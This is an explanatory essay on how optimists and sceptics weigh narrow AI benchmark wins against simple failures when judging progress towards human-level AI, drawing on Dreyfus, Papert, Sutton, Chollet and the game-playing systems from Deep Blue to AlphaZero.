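# How optimists and sceptics read narrow AI successes and simple AI failures

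## What are optimists and sceptics disagreeing about?

Researchers track artificial intelligence (AI) largely through tests, and the results are uneven. A system may beat experts at a hard task and then fail at something a child can do. Observers disagree about how much either kind of result reveals about progress towards human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

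In a hypothetical example, a system correctly labels 970 of 1,000 photographs, where people average 950, but then counts only five triangles in a line drawing that contains seven. An optimist gives more weight to the photographs, because object recognition once seemed possible only for animals with eyes and a machine now does it better than people. The optimist sees the miscount as a defect that more training will probably fix. A sceptic thinks the miscount matters more. Anyone who can see can count seven triangles, so the sceptic concludes that the system doesn't see the way people do and that its score applies only to those 1,000 photographs.

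The pair is invented, but real systems show the same pattern. In 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an international expert assessment. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* gives counting objects as an example.

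"Optimist" here means someone who reads such results as large progress towards human-level AI, or who expects human-level AI soon. A sceptic doubts that the results show much progress. Both words describe views about how fast AI is progressing, not whether that progress is good. In *From So Simple a Beginning*, Shadbolt (2022) argued that AI able to handle widely differing tasks was unlikely to arrive any time soon, which makes him a sceptic, even though he saw reasons in the same essay to be hopeful about what AI could do for human intelligence. Someone who expects human-level AI within three years and dreads it is an optimist. A person can also be an optimist on one question and a sceptic on another, for instance by expecting machines to overtake mathematicians soon while doubting that they will soon learn a job the way a new employee does.

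### The vocabulary, and what "narrow" now describes

The photograph test is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Getting 970 right when a human gets 950 is a narrow success, a result at or above human level on one defined task. The miscount is a brittle failure, an error on a task people find trivial, made by a system that does well on tasks that look harder. Transfer means applying what was learned on one task to another. For example, someone who drives a car needs only a little practice to drive a van. General ability is whatever lets a system do well across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A new clerk shows it by handling an angry customer and an unexplained spreadsheet in the first week. Human-level AI would be a system that could do the thinking of a clerk, a pharmacist and a tax inspector. Many sources call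 this idea, or a similar one, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

The word "narrow" used to describe machines. IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go, and neither could do anything else. Shadbolt saw moving an ability from one task to another as the basic difficulty of AI. But his essay described the beginnings of a different approach, in which developers train one large model on broad data and then adapt it to many uses.

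That approach has since become the usual one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, is a single model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* lists its scores as 98% on expert-level mathematics problems, 95.9% on rebuilding objects in design code and 41.4% on multi-step business workflows. Each of those tests covers a small part of what people do. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes the model's cybersecurity results as "narrow by design", referring to the measurement.

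General-purpose models have changed both sides' arguments. Sceptics could once show that Deep Blue was not general by pointing out that it could not play draughts. That argument does not work against a model that takes tests in mathematics, law and programming, though sceptics can still ask whether good results on many small tests extend to work that no test covers. Failures, on the other hand, have become more informative. Deep Blue's inability to count triangles was uninformative because it was not built to count them, but when a model sold as general-purpose miscounts, it fails at a task within its advertised range.

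Some of the old narrowness remains. heise online reports that improvements come increasingly from "post-training", the refinement of a model for specific tasks after its main training. A general model's high score may therefore come partly from training on that kind of task, and outsiders often can't tell how much.

### Three inferences

An argument from a benchmark result to the conclusion that "human-level AI is near" contains three inferences: from the score to a skill, from the skill to general ability, and from general ability to how far away human-level AI is or when it will arrive. People who seem to disagree about the whole argument often disagree about only one of these inferences.

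In the invented case, the inference from score to skill is that a system with 970 right answers can recognise objects. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so that a model with a good mark on a mathematics benchmark gets credit for mathematical reasoning in general. AI benchmarks have a poor record on construct validity, a term from the social sciences for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition, or none, of what they were meant to measure, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

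*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks, found that model rankings agreed about as well between benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, as between benchmarks with the same label. If the labels identified different skills, rankings should agree more closely within a label. The result also makes it harder to infer a particular skill from a particular score. It doesn't clearly support the sceptics, though, because a single broad ability that helped with every test could produce the same pattern.

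The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a more radical objection in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin concludes that we should judge intelligence by what produced the answers as well as by whether they are right. We infer understanding from a person's answers partly because we know that a human brain produced them. Defenders of the machines reply that we never look inside other people's heads either. Maudlin's argument seems sound as a claim about what is possible, but it leaves open how much a given score should change our minds about a system that is plainly not a look-up table and whose workings we only partly understand.

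Even if a system really has the skill it displays, that isn't enough to show general ability. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than any person and can do nothing else. A system with many skills is a harder case. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. That fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Reynolds argues that success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning likewise fits the hypothesis of a general capability, but also fits hypotheses on which success depends on familiar formats, overlap with the training data or the shortness of the tasks. All these hypotheses predict the same results on the test battery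 but different results on tasks outside it.

To tell which reading is right, an evaluator has to change the condition under suspicion, for example by making the tasks long or the format unusual, and see whether performance holds up, rather than run more tests of the same sort. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) states the general rule that a broader inference from a score needs more evidence to support it.

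Reynolds adds a point about chains of inference that explains much of the talking past each other. Write $C_1$ for one inference, $C_2$ for the next, and $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ for "the evidence for $C$ is good enough for the purpose". Then

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1),$$

where $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the combined inference that runs $C_1$ first and $C_2$ afterwards. Good evidence for each link doesn't add up to good evidence for the chain. The two bodies of evidence may depend on the same data, for instance, so that they lend each other less support than they seem to. Sometimes the links don't even meet, because one noun covers two different things. In the photograph case, someone might have good evidence that the system's "vision" extends to new photographs of the same kind, and good evidence from psychology that people with sound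 vision can also judge distances and count objects. Joined together, these suggest that the system can count triangles. But the first study concerned a labelling skill in a machine and the second concerned human eyesight.

Small differences at each link also build up. Suppose, with numbers made up for the purpose, that one person gives each inference a 90% chance of holding provided the one before it holds, and another gives each 60%. The first ends with about 73% for the whole argument and the second with about 22%. Neither finds any single step absurd. (These are odds for one argument, not for human-level AI, which either of them may expect or doubt on other grounds, such as the growth of computing power.)

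Reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show that people can accept a score as evidence of skill without fully accepting it as evidence of general ability. The score came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness (the software around a model during a test) and 99.9% with another that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, accepted the result as evidence of skill, calling it a step change in the ability to solve novel environments on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. He also saw "meaningful progress towards generalization", but declined to call the model AGI. According to Live Science, the foundation's reason is that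 closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out the open-endedness of the world.

Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, granted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming but denied that good benchmark results amount to general ability. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at "about this time".

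### Human level, by whose definition?

How far AI is from human level depends on how human level is defined, and definitions differ. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from an informal definition, quoted by Daily Nous commenters: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They look for breadth across fields and real competence within them. They don't require perfection, a human-like design or the ability to act unprompted, according to Erika Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California. They conclude that current language models already meet this standard.

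In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence, weight each at 10%, and measure them with adapted human tests. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 points out of 10 for visual processing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total is 57%, where 100% is AGI. A model with these scores presumably meets the standard of Chen and colleagues, who accept gaps if a model is very strong in many fields, but not that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who require full marks in every domain.

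Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester classes GPT-6 Astra as an early form of competent AGI, while the AGI Society holds that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several families of definition and argues that they measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that even the word "human" can be interpreted in different ways, since people differ widely in schooling, culture and access to tools.

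Forecast dates also depend on how the milestone is defined. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys, now a few years old, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are nearly seventy years apart, though a layman could easily take the two descriptions to mean the same event.

The disagreement is only partly about words. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's models, among others. People who agree on a definition and a score can still disagree about how long the missing 43 points will take, or about whether a system that gained them would perform well outside the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

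## Is a win at one task a step towards general intelligence?

Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since about 1960 over whether skill at one task is a step towards general ability, even when a system really has the skill its score suggests. One of the oldest versions of the argument is about translation.

In the 1950s researchers built mechanical dictionaries, programs that replaced each word of a text with a word in another language. Progress was quick, and many people in the field felt that a working translation system was close. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes a 1960 survey by the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wrote that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few remaining were very hard. Counting solved problems can therefore be misleading. To use made-up numbers, if a translation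 system requires solving 90 problems that take a month each and ten that take ten years each, a team that has solved the 90 easy ones has solved 90% of the problems but done only about 7% of the work.

Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy". Dreyfus, who was still arguing the point in 2012, defined it as the assumption that every improvement in a program, however small, moves the field further along "a continuum at the end of which is AI" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

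Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, lists four fallacies that she thinks make predictions about AI overconfident. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which somebody announced as a step towards something much larger. She thinks, as Dreyfus did, that people who make such announcements overlook common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing. The "expert systems" of the 1980s failed because they lacked it. Human experts wrote down the rules they worked by, but they also relied on knowledge that they never thought to write down, so the programs often broke down in unfamiliar situations.

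The Bullshit Machines, a website critical of the claims made for language models, finds the same fallacy in much of today's optimism. It describes the fallacy as the idea that surprisingly large recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable. It mocks, for example, the hope that language models can't do maths yet but will only get better. They did get better at maths, as the 2025 Olympiad results showed, but the argument is still bad because nothing made that improvement inevitable.

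### What the monkey analogy assumes

A monkey climbing a tree gets nearer the moon, but however well it climbs, it can't go higher than the treetop. The analogy therefore fits an AI method only if the method has a limit that falls short of the goal. It also assumes that climbing teaches nothing useful for building rockets. If researchers reach a method's limit but carry their data, tools and computers over to the next one, the early work was progress of a kind.

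An early success is weak evidence about whether a method will reach general intelligence, because methods that will stall halfway and methods that will get there both tend to do well at the start. The sceptics seem right about this, but it only removes a reason for optimism. A sceptic who also claims that today's method will stall needs separate evidence for that.

In 1965 Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four areas to show where digital computers would reach their limits. He argued that they could handle the first two, rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, draughts and elementary logic. They could handle the third, which included chess and Go, only to a small extent, because the possible moves multiply too fast to count out. They could not handle the fourth at all. It included riddles, the translation of natural language and the recognition of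 varied or distorted patterns, which depend on a context that nobody can spell out in advance. He concluded that the boundary was near, and that significant developments beyond it "must await computers of an entirely different sort".

This was a claim that later events could test, and it failed. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Mitchell, who is no enthusiast, lists translation, speech recognition and image recognition among the major advances that deep neural networks have brought since about 2010, and those networks run on digital computers. (The optimists' dates were no better. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.)

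Dreyfus thought the digital computer itself was the obstacle, but his defenders can say that his real target was hand-written rules. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities, which is a fair description of a neural network. On that reading, hand-written rules did have a limit, and researchers got past it by changing the method. That seems a reasonable reading of the history.

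### What would show that a method has a ceiling?

The most conclusive evidence that a success leads no further would be a proof. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed mathematically that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, so the approach seemed to have reached its limit. But Mitchell describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep networks, which have many layers and don't share its limits. A proof covers only the machine it describes, and researchers can build a different one, so the perceptron's limits didn't make it worthless as a first step.

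Without a proof, it is natural to look for a plateau, where results stop improving although people keep trying. Dreyfus thought he had found one in chess. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a reduced board, and nine years later he saw only one improvement, which was that machines now played badly on a full-sized board. Much better programs soon followed, so his example shows how easily an observer can mistake a pause for a plateau. A plateau counts as a ceiling only if people have tried more computing power, more data and competent engineering, and found that none of them helped.

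A sceptic can also name abilities that don't improve while scores elsewhere rise. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and asserts that large language models have made no progress on any of them. This claim is useful because it is specific enough to be tested. Continual learning looks like the strongest example, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. The claim is much harder to defend for generalization now that the president of the ARC Prize Foundation has seen meaningful progress on it in GPT-6 Astra.

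### What Papert answered

A year before the perceptron proofs, Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). The memo answered papers from 1965 to 1967, so it addressed Dreyfus's claims about stagnation and a nearby boundary, not the monkey analogy or the later definition of the fallacy. Papert wrote that he objected only to the quality of Dreyfus's arguments, not to the conclusions as such.

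Papert separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what programs could already do. Papert thought the first was either vague or trivial. There are things no computer can do, but people can't do them either, and knowing that a limit exists doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know where it is.

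Papert objected that Dreyfus's evidence of stagnation was old. Most of it came from an anthology of the field's earliest experiments, and the chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly still full of bugs. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and had twice described one losing to a ten-year-old. Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

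Papert then asked whether Greenblatt's program was a "significant development". If it wasn't, because it was still far from champion level, the "near" boundary was beyond the level at which most people play chess. If it was, Dreyfus had already gone wrong once by relying on the kind of evidence he used to locate boundaries.

Two of Papert's complaints about Dreyfus's method still apply. Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether computers can play chess, when the useful question is how well a given computer plays. He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert also distinguished four barriers to a project: absolute limits on computation, gaps in theory, lack of money and lack of talented people. Only the first two resemble reaching the top of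 a tree while trying to climb to the moon. A project that has run out of money can resume when it gets more funding.

None of this justifies inferring general intelligence from an early win, and Papert didn't try to justify it. He wrote that a program that does just one thing well is at best like a savant. In his view, a truly intelligent system would need a great deal of knowledge and would therefore have to be large, so it made no sense to give weight to the failures of very small experiments. By the same reasoning, their successes can't have meant much either, though he didn't dwell on this.

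### Why optimists count the wins

The best-known argument for taking narrow wins seriously is about methods. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) finds a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then the improvement levels off. Meanwhile computing power keeps getting cheaper, and eventually somebody wins with a simpler method that uses far more of it. Two such methods, in his account, are search, which works through large numbers of possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system using data or experience.

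His first case is chess. When massive search beat the world champion, most researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game were dismayed and said that brute force was not a general strategy. Two decades later, search combined with learning from games the program played against itself won at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer vision followed a similar course.

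This is a serious reply to the monkey analogy, because the technique that improves works on many tasks. A monkey whose climbing technique also worked on cliffs, cables and the outsides of buildings would be a better bet for reaching the moon than an ordinary monkey, but still not a good one. Sutton compares methods with each other, and search and learning can beat hand-built knowledge without reaching human level. He also chose his cases afterwards, and all of them are victories, so we can't tell from them how often a method scaled well for a time and then stalled.

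A general method can produce narrow systems, as search did in Deep Blue and AlphaGo. DeepMind's later AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go, but trained separately for each. Sutton wanted systems "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Language models learn largely from what people have already written, so it is debatable whether they follow his advice.

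Sutton and Dreyfus both think that programs built from human rules level off, but they disagree about what lies beyond those rules. Sutton's history of AI research is better evidence for the levelling off than anything Dreyfus had in 1965.

In 2005, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow" as developers combined many methods into intricate designs and programs grew more flexible (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). He was right that AI would become broader, since today's language models are far broader than anything available in 2005. But this didn't happen simply through existing narrow systems broadening and merging. Deep Blue stayed narrow, and developers moved on to large models trained on broad data.

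Chen and colleagues consider current models broad enough to count as general intelligence already. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their conclusion to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how something functions, not what it is made of. His objection differs from the sceptics' usual one, and it would stand even if there were no limit to what the models could do.

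Optimists also complain that sceptics say a task requires intelligence until a machine can do it, and then call it mere calculation. This pattern is known as the AI effect. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reputedly said that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. Dreyfus, for example, wrote in a footnote that programs that copied the procedures of investment bankers had no bearing on artificial intelligence, and merely showed that some human activities are simple and stereotyped enough to reduce to rules. Papert observed that a determined critic can keep demanding one more line of proof for ever.

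Sometimes, though, people reclassify a task because they have learned from the result. Before 1997, one could reasonably suspect that world-class chess needed judgement that would also be useful elsewhere. Deep Blue's win showed that it didn't, so people had good reason to think less of chess as a test. A critic is more suspect if they do this every time and never say beforehand what would count. By the early 1960s, the computer scientist Paul Armer had suggested a remedy, which was to pick a clearly defined task that only humans could do, agree that it involved thinking, and wait to see whether a machine could do it. To his credit, Dreyfus accepted the challenge and offered translation, riddles and pattern recognition.

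Optimists also reclassify tasks as not really AI. When Dreyfus pointed out that machines that could read print had been slow to arrive, Papert replied that building one was so straightforward in principle that it hardly deserved to be called artificial intelligence.

### Skill and the speed of learning it

A score doesn't show how a system acquired its skill. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined intelligence with this problem in mind in a 2019 paper. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount, he found that AI researchers often switched between two ideas of intelligence, success at particular tasks and the ability to adapt to unfamiliar ones. He favours the second, and defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what its designers built in and how much experience it has had. By this definition, a program can play chess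 extremely well with almost no intelligence.

Take an invented test made up of pattern puzzles with four possible answers each, so that guessing scores 25%. Three systems take it.

| System | Practice puzzles before the test | Built-in knowledge | Test score | Score on a new kind of puzzle after 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | None | 80% | 25% |
| B | 20 | None | 80% | 80% |
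| C | 0 | Rules for this kind of puzzle | 80% | 25% |

Programs A, B and C all score 80% on puzzles where guessing would score 25%. A needed a million examples to reach that score and B needed twenty, so B gained 50,000 times as much from each one. At A's average rate, twenty examples of a new kind of puzzle would raise its score by about a thousandth of a point. C didn't learn anything, because its programmers had worked out the rules themselves. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which program produced it. An optimist is likely to picture B, and a sceptic A or C.

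The distinction is harder to apply to real systems, because it isn't obvious what counts as practice. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's remark that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode a billion years of experience. If evolution counts as practice, people learn more slowly than they seem to. Similarly, a language model may train on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes and then pick up a new kind of puzzle from a handful of examples. It is an A if its training counts as practice, and a B if only those examples do.

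Efficiency also matters more for some forecasts than for others. A company that wants to automate bookkeeping and can get a million examples will find A good enough. B has the advantage where the work keeps changing or a million examples don't exist, as in most new jobs and all new science. Chollet started the series of tests that includes ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system learns.

### No single scale

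Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think that optimists and sceptics both wrongly assume there is a scale of intelligence. Optimists see a win as movement up the scale, and sceptics see a silly error as proof of a low position on it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Even a very simple system succeeds at some tasks, and no system succeeds at all of them. To rank two systems, someone would have to list the possible tasks and decide how much each one counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to do this. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, might give a very different figure. The ten equal weights that Hendrycks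 and colleagues use would be one of many such choices.

They expect AI to be what they call "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within a single field. If intelligence were measured on a single scale, an error no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, would be enough to place a system far below us. Without that scale, the error on its own shows only that the system has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody takes our susceptibility to optical illusions as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

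Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. Among people, a high score may go along with wider abilities, but this needn't hold for a machine that reaches the score by other means. A single success therefore doesn't justify a conclusion about general ability, and neither does a single bizarre failure.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following the philosopher Susan Schneider, draw a practical lesson for forecasters from this view. Forecasters who expect a machine that resembles an ordinary person across the board to warn them that superintelligence is next may never see one. A system could become enormously capable while still making mistakes that would be obvious to a child.

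A single result doesn't prove that a system has broad ability, but forecasters can often use weaker evidence. If a system with broad ability is somewhat more likely to produce the result than one without it, the result should make forecasters somewhat more confident that the system has broad ability. How much more confident depends on how closely different abilities are correlated.

### What if abilities rise together?

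Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that reducing intelligence to a single line throws away a huge amount of information, to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. As evidence that the correlations are weak, they cite research on animals and the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intelligence consists of several fairly separate capacities. Gardner's view is shaky support. Many psychologists reject it because they have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

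The strength of the correlation makes a large difference to what one success can reveal. Let $z_A$ be a system's score on task A, measured in standard deviations above the average for comparable systems, and let $r$ be the correlation between scores on A and B. The best straight-line prediction for task B is

$$\hat{z}_B = r\,z_A,$$

and the score on A accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variation on B. If $r$ is 0.3, a system two standard deviations above average on A should be about 0.6 above on B, and A accounts for only 9% of the variation. If $r$ is 0.9, the prediction rises to 1.8 and the share to 81%. In a world like that, an optimist who infers wide ability from one strong score is doing something quite sensible.

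Some evidence suggests that AI systems are closer to this second case, since model rankings agree about as well between benchmarks with different labels as between benchmarks with the same label. But the prediction compares AI systems with each other, not with people, as another invented example shows.

| | Mathematics | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 10 |
| Newer model | 60 | 15 |
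| Newest model | 80 | 20 |
| Typical person | 70 | 98 |

The two skills are perfectly correlated across the three models. The newest model ranks first and the old one last whatever positive weights someone gives the skills, so the complaint about arbitrary weights doesn't apply to comparisons among the models. It does apply to the comparison with the person, who leads the newest model by 84 to 50 with equal weights but falls behind if mathematics gets more than about 89% of the weight.

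Strong correlations would therefore defeat part of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim. Researchers could rank AI systems on one scale, at least for the abilities tested, and a record score in mathematics would be good evidence that a model also counts better than its predecessors. But even with a perfect correlation, AI systems could still have a strange profile of strengths and weaknesses compared with people. The record score would not be evidence that the model counts as well as a person, and a ridiculous miscount would not be evidence that its mathematics is worse than a person's.

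The cause of the correlation also matters. Scores may rise together because one underlying ability helps with everything, or because the companies with the most money train their models on everything. In the second case, the correlation could disappear as soon as a company trained hard for one test and neglected the rest, and a win on that test would be very weak evidence of other skills.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could also answer that the range of possible goals and environments is vastly wider than any set of tests, so correlations among existing tests settle nothing about the rest. That is true, but defending their thesis this way makes it less useful to a forecaster, because most definitions of human-level AI concern tasks that humans do. The list of those tasks is long, but people can sample from it and weight the tasks by hours worked or wages paid. The weights would be open to dispute,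 as they are in a price index, but economists can still tell when prices are rising even though different baskets of goods give different rates of inflation.

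## What did the victories in games show?

Games gave AI its first famous wins over human experts. They also make transfer easier to study than most other tasks do, because a programmer can examine each part of a chess program and see which would be useful in Go.

### Deep Blue and search

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It chose its moves by searching through the legal moves from the current position, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It could rarely search as far as checkmate, so it stopped at some depth and scored the positions it had reached, using a formula for things like the value of the remaining pieces and the safety of the king. Then it worked back to the current position, assuming that each side would pick its best move.

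Suppose the program has two possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. After the first move, the replies lead to positions worth +3 and −2 to the program. After the second, they lead to +1 and 0. The first move offers the best outcome, but a competent opponent would answer it with the reply worth −2, so the program plays the second.

This procedure works in any game where two players take turns and can see everything. The scoring formula doesn't carry over to Go, which has no kings to protect. IBM's engineers wrote the formula with help from grandmasters and built much of it into special chips, which examined up to about 200 million positions a second. The search was also little help in Go at first. A chess position typically allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences. A Go position allows about 250, so the same search means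 nearly 4 billion. Nobody knew how to write a good formula for judging who was winning in Go, either.

*Newsweek* advertised the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". When Deep Blue won, sceptics said it had only calculated. They were right that its skill did not transfer to other tasks. IBM retired the machine, and Go professionals stayed ahead of computers for almost two more decades.

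### AlphaGo and learned judgement

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions instead of relying on a written formula. Its developers trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. They trained another network to estimate, from a position, who would win. AlphaGo combined the two with a search that concentrates on promising moves. For each move $a$ in a position $s$, a search of this kind computes

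$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

and explores the move with the highest total. $Q$ is the average result of the move in the search so far, $P$ is the probability that the first network gives it, $N(s)$ counts the moves tried from this position, $N(s,a)$ counts how many of those tries went to this move, and $c$ sets how adventurous the search is.

For example, after 100 tries, move A might have had 80, with an average result of 0.52 and a network probability of 0.5. Move B would have had 20, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3. If $c$ is 1, A totals about 0.58 and B about 0.64, so the next try goes to B. B's average is slightly lower, but it is less certain because it comes from fewer tries.

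In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The result was less surprising than people sometimes remember. On the eve of the match, forecasters on the site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, read a lot into AlphaGo's early games. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) focused on how the games had looked even to human players but AlphaGo had won anyway, which he thought might be typical of superhuman play. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note conceding that the loss at least partly invalidated the post.

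He also thought AlphaGo mattered for AI in general, because human masters learn Go with the same general-purpose cortex they use for everything else, and the program's networks seemed to have some of the same ability. In *[Link] AlphaGo*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that this argument "proves too much". When programs first beat professionals at draughts and chess, someone could have said that search was the foundation of intelligence and that only details remained. But programs still couldn't beat professionals at Go, even though Go players have the same kind of cortex as chess players.

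The objection is a good one, since the argument would have misled anyone who used it in 1997. But AlphaGo differed from Deep Blue in a relevant way. Its main component was a neural network, and neural networks had already worked on photographs and video games, while Deep Blue's chess formula had no record outside chess.

Loukides and Lorica were more sceptical in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, which the technology publisher O'Reilly released the same year. They wrote that AlphaGo couldn't play chess "even on a basic level" and that its code contained a lot of hand-crafted knowledge. They thought the same general approach could probably master chess, but the software itself could not. They added that no collection of narrow systems would ever amount to general intelligence, which depends on how well abilities work together.

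### AlphaZero and self-play

DeepMind tested the "probably" within two years. In October 2017 it announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go and no human games at all. It used a single network, with random settings at first, both to suggest moves and to predict the winner. The program played against itself, using search to choose each move. For every position it recorded how the search had divided its attention among the moves, and who eventually won. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

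$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a ,$$

leaving out a term that keeps the network's settings small. Here $z$ is the actual result and $v$ the network's prediction of it, while $\pi_a$ is the share of the search's attention that went to move $a$ and $p_a$ is the network's first guess for that move. The first part of the formula teaches the network to predict winners, and the second teaches it to guess straight away what the search took a long time to find. Search with the improved network then finds better moves, which become the next lesson.

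Self-play training works because a network with search plays better than the same network alone, so the network can always learn from moves slightly better than its own. After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same procedure to chess, shogi and Go. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. Chess programmers complained that the time and memory settings had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind's fuller 2018 paper reported another 1,000 games under fairer conditions, with AlphaZero winning 155 and losing six.

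| System | What people supplied | What it learned | Work needed to switch to another board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, scoring formula, opening moves, chess chips | Very little | New formula, openings and chips |
| AlphaGo | Rules, human games, some hand-made features | Which moves to consider, who is winning | New game records and features, fresh training |
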